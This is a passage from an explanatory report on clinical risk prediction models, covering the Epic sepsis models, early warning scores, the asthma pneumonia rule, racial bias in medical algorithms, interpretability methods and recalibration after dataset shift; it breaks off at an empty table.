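The model's inputs include antibiotics, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can change the score. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore seems to have come from the doctors' suspicions. The last row may somewhat understate the model's accuracy, because an earlier cut-off leaves it with less data, and doctors also order fluids and blood tests for other reasons. But if the choice of cut-off can move the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47, the difference between Epic's figure and Michigan's does not isolate the shift gap.

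A study by Lyons and colleagues, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors, finds research* (2023), gives a better idea of how performance varied between hospitals. The researchers used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at all nine.

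The sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. At the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both AUROCs were 0.72. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, some of the variation reflects case mix rather than a change in how the predictors relate to sepsis. The rate of sepsis can't explain all of the variation, though, because one hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60.

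The number of alerts could also change suddenly. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a surge in sepsis alerts at hospitals in four health systems at the start of the pandemic. Severe COVID-19 can look like sepsis, so the extra alerts were not necessarily wrong, but staff had to respond to them at a very busy time.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert at some point for 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, and half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. At UCHealth, a group of hospitals in Colorado, the model outperformed a simple early warning score, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff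 had drawn blood for a lactate test, a common check for sepsis.

Using a simple regression did not make Epic's model reliable at new hospitals, but the simple form probably wasn't the main problem. Penalised regressions performed well in several of the comparisons over time and across hospitals. Epic's choice of outcome and its use of doctors' treatment decisions as inputs look like more serious faults, and a black-box model could have had the same faults.

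### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees instead of regression. The new version also replaces the old outcome with Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis by organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters.

Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

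| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for catching 60% of cases | Patients with an alert who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. This doesn't show that trees are better than regression for this task, because the developers trained only the new version on recent local data and with the same definition of sepsis that the test used. A regression refitted in the same way might have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't include one.

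The high AUROCs are also partly due to the choice of patients. Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, while the 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients. Including people who go home the same day widens the case mix, which raises the AUROC. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, 68% of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. With two other official definitions of sepsis, the overall AUROC was 0.85 and 0.94.

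The new version seems to depend less on doctors having already noticed the problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROCs fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. Excluding scores from after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC to 0.75, still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

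Local training may not be essential for ranking patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, within the range Wong and colleagues found for tuned models.

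However, staff see a new score every 15 minutes, rather than one per patient, and must decide each time whether to act on it. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested, for every hour of each stay, whether a high score in the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. On this test, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

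Dutta and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.84, for predicting sepsis within eight hours. Their model was trained locally, but the way the figure was calculated may also explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. This removes any credit a model gets for giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis occurs.

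How much the new version helps also depends on how a hospital works. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan, so a hospital with a slower laboratory would get less help from the same model.

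### Six scores at seven hospitals

The largest comparison of point scores with commercial systems comes from Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. It measured how well each score predicted whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

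NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the older MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) are public and simple enough to calculate by hand. The other three scores, the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index and eCART (which uses boosted trees), are commercial. The last column of the table gives the share of high scores that were followed by death or transfer within 24 hours. For this column, the researchers set each score's threshold to catch about as many events as a NEWS total of 5.

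| Score | Type | AUROC, all hospitals | Lowest and highest AUROC at one hospital | High scores followed by an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Public point score | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Public point score | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 | 6.3% |
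| MEWS | Public point score | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 | 8.2% |

eCART came first at every hospital. Compared with NEWS at a total of 5, it would have raised alerts for 41,540 fewer patients while missing only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. It also varied least between hospitals. At the one with the oldest patients, the Epic index fell to 0.727 and NEWS to 0.784, but eCART still reached 0.866. This is one of the clearest cases of a black box that is both more accurate than a point score and at least as consistent from one hospital to another.

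NEWS in turn beat the Epic index at all seven hospitals. NEWS and the Rothman Index did about equally well on AUROC, with each scoring higher at three hospitals and the two tying at the seventh, but NEWS gave fewer false alarms. At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS total of 7, the typical warning came 11 hours before the event with eCART, 8 hours with NEWS and 1 hour with the Epic index. The MEWS result in the last column of the table is misleadingly good because the MEWS threshold caught fewer events than the other thresholds did.

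Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Boosted trees can handle interactions and missing values, and eCART uses dozens of extra inputs, including trends. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. None of the other scores include these, although a point score could, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the trees from that of the extra inputs. NEWS includes eCART's most important input, the need for extra oxygen, but the Rothman Index and MEWS don't.

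The test was not fully independent. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, and four of the nine authors, including one who works at Yale, also appear on Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The researchers calculated eCART and the point scores afterwards from the records, while the Epic and Rothman scores ran live. Staff who saw a high live score might have prevented a death, making the score look wrong, or moved the patient to intensive care, making it look right. But the results were similar whether or not hospitals sent the alerts to nurses' phones.

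The study ranks the scores by accuracy at Yale and doesn't show how much accuracy each had lost since its development. The Royal College of Physicians created NEWS for British hospitals, so Yale was far from its original setting. The Epic index seems to have lost very little accuracy. According to Patel and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.80 at the three sites where Epic tested it and 0.79 across 15 sets of results from outside researchers. NEWS was more accurate than the Epic index at Yale, but the index was about as accurate there as Epic had reported, so its weak result was not a failure to transfer.

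A model's secrecy is thus a poor guide to its shift gap. Epic has not disclosed how either of its models works, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that the structure of the Deterioration Index is unpublished. Yet this model performed roughly as advertised, while the first sepsis model did not. NEWS does not always outperform the Deterioration Index, either. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies of the two scores at other university hospitals, and the Epic index appeared to do better in two of them. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and in one the definition included calls to an emergency team, which staff may have made because the Epic score was high.

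### Newer tests and patient outcomes

Studies from other hospitals also tend to favour machine learning over NEWS. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) compares VC-MAES, an AI score, with NEWS at a Korean hospital. With thresholds that gave false alarms in less than 5% of cases, VC-MAES caught 59% of cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care, while NEWS caught 38%. The study was retrospective, so it could not test whether staff would have acted on the alerts.

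A neural network can also transfer well. Sepsis Watch, developed at a large university hospital, had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites of a community health system in Ohio. As with Epic's second version, these high figures may partly depend on which patients the test included.

NEWS2 has obvious limits. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out that experts designed it from clinical experience and that it ignores age, frailty and laboratory results. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* reports that, at the usual threshold of 5, NEWS2 catches 72% of serious events within 24 hours and staff must assess about eight patients for each event caught. The first Epic model drew criticism at Michigan for a similar workload, but it caught only a third of its cases.

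Better predictions help patients only if staff respond to them in time and have a treatment that works. Evidence that patients benefit is weak for every kind of score. *Predicting patient deterioration* cites research in which NEWS reduced deaths, but *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from early warning scores combined with emergency teams. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) mentions only one trial that randomized individual patients, which found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

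*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) discusses two studies of AI sepsis warnings. In one, deaths were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose care team confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both could affect survival. The other compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced a neural network and found a 17% relative reduction, after adjusting for changes in the patients and existing trends.

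At one hospital, after staff began using the first Epic sepsis model as a screening test, mortality among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Other changes at the hospital could explain the fall. A poor model may also help by prompting staff to look at patients again, in which case their response matters more than the model's AUROC.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026) describes the plan for VITAL-MD, a randomised trial in which groups of care teams switch to an AI warning system one group at a time, in random order. Comparing each group before and after its switch, and with groups still waiting, helps separate the system's effect from other changes over time.

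## What people can find by reading a model

A doctor who read the formula of the first Epic Sepsis Model might have questioned its use of antibiotics as an input before any hospital started using the model. The argument that people can correct interpretable models depends on such faults being visible in the model, on someone noticing them, and on someone being able to correct them.

### The asthma rule

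*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

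Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, so hospitals usually admitted those who also had asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, intensive treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

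The rule was therefore accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients in this way. But if hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have caused a dataset shift by sending asthma patients home without the treatment that made their risk low.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the danger. The held-out patients had received the same kind of care, so the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate. The same would be true at any other hospital that gave similar care, so the model could have passed an external validation. A person with medical knowledge could see the fault by reading the rule.

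The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but rejected it because they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing just one coefficient.

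A person can also test a black-box model for a suspected fault by changing one entry in a patient's record and running the model again, but it is hard to know which entry to change.

### What an additive model added

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 variables for 14,199 patients. The model had 56 terms, one for each variable and ten for pairs of variables. It was readable without being less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.857 on held-out patients, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

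The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care. The original project's logistic regression was readable, but the project had not recognised the last two patterns, either because the regression didn't contain them or because nobody noticed them.

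The curve for heart rate revealed an oddity in the records, which gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero and contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled them had apparently entered zero for every normal or unmeasured rate. If another hospital entered a real value, such as 80, the model would have to make a prediction from a heart rate absent from its training data.

Because the terms are added together, a person can change one and leave the others alone. Suppose a patient's other values give a risk of 10% and the asthma term subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds, which lowers the predicted risk to 6.9%. Deleting the term raises the prediction to 10%, and changing the term to +0.4 raises it to 14.2%. Hospitals treated most asthma patients intensively, so the data can't show which figure is right for a patient sent home, and doctors have to choose. The edited model will probably look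 slightly less accurate on the old records.

Caruana warns that removing the asthma variable from the data before fitting doesn't solve the problem. Wheezing was also one of the 46 variables, so a new model could learn part of the same pattern from it, and a reader would be less likely to recognise the pattern there. He also points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep the asthma term as it was. Whether the term is a fault depends on what the model is used for, which a reader can't learn from its formula.

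Some patterns in a readable model remain hard to interpret. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the researchers could not rule out chance or the influence of other variables.

Reading also becomes impractical as models grow. The same paper describes an additive model for hospital readmission with more than 4,400 terms. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take over 12 hours. The researchers instead sort the terms by how much each affects a particular patient's prediction. This helps a doctor understand that prediction but could miss a fault that affects other patients.

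### Race in kidney and birth calculators

Doctors use a person's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well their kidneys filter blood. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) explains that the two most widely used equations also included whether the person was Black, and gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function. The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

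The multiplier could delay a Black patient's transplant. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis start accruing waiting time for a kidney once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9 with it, and had to become sicker before accruing any waiting time.

Critics could find the race multiplier in the 2009 kidney function equation without patient records, because it was printed in the equation. A replacement without race still came only 12 years later, and people disagreed about whether the multiplier was a fault. In validation studies, the 2021 equation underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others. Reading the 2009 equation showed how it used race, but could not settle whether earlier treatment for Black patients justified the new equation's errors.

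Removing the term affected care less than its critics had hoped. Stanford HAI describes a study of 574,194 adults at Stanford's hospitals and clinics in which the new equation reclassified some Black patients into more severe stages of kidney disease, but referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change meaningfully.

The effect on transplants was clearer. HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a rule, in force since January 2023, that requires American hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black patients disadvantaged by the old calculation. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had gained time by June 2025. They gained just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases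 Black patient transplants*, and the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients.

Hospitals could make this correction because the equation was public and needed few inputs. They could calculate when a patient would have qualified, but only if they had an old creatinine result. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received extra time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Most of the others had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

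A childbirth calculator published in 2007 had a similar fault. It estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will give birth vaginally if she tries. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) reports that the calculator lowered this chance by 5 to 15 percentage points for Black and Hispanic women compared with similar white women. In one example, the estimate was 64.5% without race and 48.2% with it.

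These two figures fall on either side of 60%. According to *Automating Racism*, women who attempted a vaginal birth with a score below 60% had twice the rate of complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor could therefore have used a score of 48.2% as a reason to recommend surgery. Vyas and colleagues objected that the calculator might be adding to racial disparities. They also noted that its makers had identified marital status and insurance as relevant but left them out. The makers later replaced race with medical history, such as high blood pressure.

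In both cases, users had to enter race as an input. If the models had been black boxes with published lists of inputs, readers would still have known that they used race, and anyone able to run them could have measured its effect by changing that input. The two cases are therefore at least as strong an argument for publishing a model's inputs and letting outsiders run it as they are for using simple formulas.

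### A bias in the choice of outcome

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe another racial bias, which they found without reading the model. American health systems use the model, a commercial algorithm, to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The researchers compared its risk scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

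Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without the bias, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care, and doctors and hospitals treated this as a measure of need. But Black patients have lower health care costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they are less likely to receive treatment. The cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for both groups, so a standard calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

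Reading the formula would probably not have helped much either. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and its coefficients would have looked reasonable for predicting cost. The important fact was the choice of outcome, which belongs in a model's documentation and can be wrong for a point score as easily as for a neural network.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer has said that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients all failed to catch the bias. When the researchers told the manufacturer, it confirmed the result on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tested a version of the algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and the number of chronic conditions. This change reduced the bias by about 85% without making the algorithm easier to read.

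People also can't detect a change in the outcome rate by reading a model. EuroSCORE's coefficients stayed the same while it increasingly overestimated deaths. Hospitals could find this only by counting deaths, so they also need statistical monitoring of predictions against outcomes.

### Whether users notice mistakes

Researchers with time to study a model found the faults described so far, but users look at a model while they have a case to decide. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether seeing how a model works helps users notice its mistakes.

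Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. In the first three experiments, the regression used either two variables or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

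After a series of ordinary apartments, participants saw a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression overvalued this apartment because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients had enough information to spot this mistake. The table compares their performance with that of participants who saw only the prediction.

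| Experiment | Participants | Main difference in design | Correction of the mistake by people who saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical American levels | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller without the warning, no significant difference with it |

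Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-variable regression were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did when it was right. On ordinary apartments, most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since both directed people's attention to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-variable regression with its coefficients, the most information shown to any group, made the worst estimates of ordinary prices.

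The researchers had found a suitable test case by reading the coefficients, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same regression helped people looking for faults in advance but hindered people pricing an apartment. The participants were not experts, so doctors reading a clinical model might do better. A nurse who adds up a score by hand also has to look at each measurement first, much as participants in the third experiment looked at each apartment, but that safeguard is lost if a computer fills in the score.

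### Explanations added to a black box

LIME and SHAP are two common methods of explaining a black box after training. LIME makes altered copies of a patient's record, runs the black box on each one, and fits a simple regression to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by calculating how much each input adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

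Suppose a black box predicts a risk of 5% for patients with neither of two factors, 10% for those with factor A alone, 15% for those with B alone and 40% for those with both. For a patient with both, A adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after B, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. B adds 10 or 30 and gets 20. Together they account for the 35 points between 5% and 40%. But a doctor who assumed that A always adds 15 points would expect a patient with A alone to have a risk of 20%, when the black box predicts 10%.

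The points in a point score are the calculation itself, so nobody has to estimate how the score is calculated. A patient with factor A gets the same points for it whatever else is in the record.

The estimates can also be poor. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six explanation methods on neural networks that predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. They removed the inputs each method ranked as important and measured how far the prediction fell, then did the same with the inputs ranked as unimportant. If an explanation is good, the prediction should fall a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

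LIME did worse than choosing inputs at random in three of the nine combinations of network and task, and so did a method called DeepLIFT. SHAP beat random choice in all nine, but explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would have taken an estimated 300 hours. A method called Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internal calculations, also beat random choice in all nine and did better than SHAP in seven. LIME used only 200 altered copies for each patient. More copies might have improved its results but would have taken even more time.

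These tests measure whether an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that influenced a prediction, not whether those inputs should have influenced it. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia network would have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but a doctor would still have had to recognise that this was dangerous.

### Clinicians and biased models

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a randomised trial that tested whether clinicians recognise such faults. Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants a series of real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of them saw explanations along with the AI's predictions, in the form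 of heatmaps highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

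For the model biased by age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density. Clinicians had to recognize these as signs of age and then infer that age was driving the prediction. A readable model would have listed "aged 80 or over" as a reason for pneumonia, which is much easier to question. But the trial didn't include a readable model, and the apartment experiments suggest that some users would have overlooked the problem even with one.

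Heatmaps had a similarly small benefit in a study of neurosurgeons. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted a type of heatmap, but such trust doesn't help if it extends to faulty models.

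Explanations may be more useful to analysts who are investigating a known problem. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury prediction*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested boosted trees across six American health systems and found that a model was likely to do worse at a new site. To explain the drop, they used SHAP to compare the effects of risk factors at different sites, and attributed it to differences in those effects. The explanations could not establish whether a difference came from the patients, their treatment or the way staff recorded the data.

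### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that these problems are a reason to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions rather than to develop better explanations. An explanation that approximates a black box must sometimes be wrong, and a doctor doesn't know for which patients. Heatmaps also don't show how a network used the parts of an image they highlight. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

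Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful variables. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model is as accurate.

London (2019) replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a hospital should ask for good evidence that a model is accurate and reliable, and not insist on understanding it.

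The comparison with aspirin has limits because a model's inputs may change when a second hospital starts to use it, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. Accuracy tests can also miss a serious fault, as with the asthma rule. A trial in which doctors used the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit could have exposed that fault, but only by putting asthma patients in danger.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about explanations of individual predictions, but they recommend thorough validation as the safeguard rather than readable models. Each method can reveal faults that the other misses. Validation can show that a model's event rate is outdated, which nobody could tell from reading the model. Someone who reads the model can question an asthma term even when it improves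 the validation results.

Whether a readable model is accurate enough depends on its type. The additive model for pneumonia supports Rudin's view, while eCART's lead over NEWS at Yale shows that a short point score can be much less accurate than a black box. The readmission model, tested on 100,823 patients from a later year, had an AUROC of 0.783, almost exactly the same as boosted trees and well above the 0.752 of logistic regression. But it needed thousands of terms, too many for anyone to check.

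### New points for a fall-risk score

*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a readable score with an explained black box. The study started with a score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to assess patients' risk of falling. Experts had originally chosen the points for its 18 yes-or-no items.

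Only 498 of about 54,000 hospital stays included a fall, and nurses try to prevent falls in patients who seem likely to have one. The researchers therefore used nurses' behaviour as the outcome, labelling patients high-risk mainly if nurses had consistently given them many intensive preventive measures, such as bed alarms and extra checks. For predicting this label, the original score had an AUROC of 0.86. Choosing new points for the same items raised it to 0.90, and XGBoost reached 0.93.

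Anyone can compare the old points with the new ones. The points for needing help to move rise from 2 to 6.5, while those for a fall in the six months before admission drop from 5 to zero. A nurse would probably ask why a previous fall no longer adds points. Other items may already account for the risk, or nurses may not give these patients more preventive measures than others. The fitting method also did not allow negative points, so the zero could hide a pattern like the one for asthma, in which a dangerous condition appears protective.

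The explanation of XGBoost is less likely to prompt the question, because it gives a previous fall a SHAP value of 0.002, one small number among many. The explanation was also less stable. The researchers took versions of both models with additional variables and varied the number of preventive measures needed to count as high-risk. Needing help to move accounted for anywhere from 11% to 35% of XGBoost's total SHAP importance. In the readable score, no item's share of the points varied by more than three percentage points, although the restrictions on the points probably contributed to this.

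A reader can question the new score's points, but needs patient outcomes to help judge them. With the same 18 items, the new points put 244 of the 498 stays with a fall in the high-risk category, up from 183. They also put 12,429 stays without a fall there, up from 7,115, so the share of high-risk stays that had a fall decreased from 2.5% to 1.9%. This doesn't prove that the new points are worse, because prevention may have stopped some falls. A hospital that distrusted the zero could restore the five points by hand and repeat the count.

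## Monitoring, updating and oversight

A hospital can restore the five points for a previous fall only because it can read the score and edit a single weight. But most of the drift in the comparisons over time left the models ranking patients about as well as before, while their predicted risks became too high or too low. A hospital can usually correct this without knowing how the model works.

### From a new intercept to a new model

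Suppose a model's predicted risks averaged 8% last year, but only 4% of the patients had the outcome. The simplest form of recalibration changes the intercept, which moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds are −2.44 for a risk of 8% and −3.18 for a risk of 4%, so a patient at the average needs a shift of about −0.74. Applying that shift to every patient multiplies their odds by 0.48, which roughly halves small risks but lowers a predicted risk of 60% only to 42%.

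The shift would be exactly −0.74 only if every patient had a predicted risk of 8%. If four-fifths of the patients have a predicted risk of 3% and the rest have 28%, the average is still 8%, but the shift that lowers it to 4% is −0.82. Analysts find the right value by fitting a logistic regression to the new data and letting only the intercept change.

If the predicted risks are also too spread out, analysts can correct the slope as well:

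new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In the table below, the middle column shows the effect of lowering the intercept by 0.74. The last column uses b = 0.8 and a = −1.22, so that a patient at 8% again moves to 4%.

| Original predicted risk | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 60% | 41.8% | 28.9% |

Both repairs need only predictions and outcomes, so they work on a neural network as well as on a point score. Engineers often apply the second to black boxes, under the name Platt scaling. At one of its two German hospitals, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* trained a neural network on one patient with sepsis for every five without, although only 1.5% of patients there had sepsis. The uncorrected predictions would have suited a hospital where a sixth of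 patients had sepsis, so the study used Platt scaling to adjust them.

For a point score, recalibration means printing new risks beside the same totals. If a vendor won't let a hospital change the risks on the screen, the hospital can move its treatment threshold instead. With the −0.74 shift, a hospital that wants to treat at a corrected risk of 10% would treat at a displayed risk of 19%.

Neither repair changes how the model ranks patients by risk, so neither can restore lost discrimination. In that case the hospital has to replace the model or refit it by estimating all its weights again from recent patients. The owner of a neural network can refit it without understanding how it works, but a hospital that receives only the scores cannot refit it.

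Refitting also needs far more data. If 40 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2.8% to 5.2%, which is enough to show that an average prediction of 8% is too high. But 40 outcomes are too few to estimate 20 new weights reliably.

Recalibration can't correct a single faulty weight. If a model wrongly subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of patients with asthma, a new intercept shifts every patient's log-odds equally, so those with asthma remain 0.4 too low relative to the rest. In an interpretable model, a person can change the faulty weight. With a black box, a hospital that already suspects the fault could add 0.4 to the predicted log-odds of every patient with asthma. But a neural network may use asthma differently in different patients, so one correction might not suit them all.

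| Repair | What it requires | Possible with a black box? |
|---|---|---|
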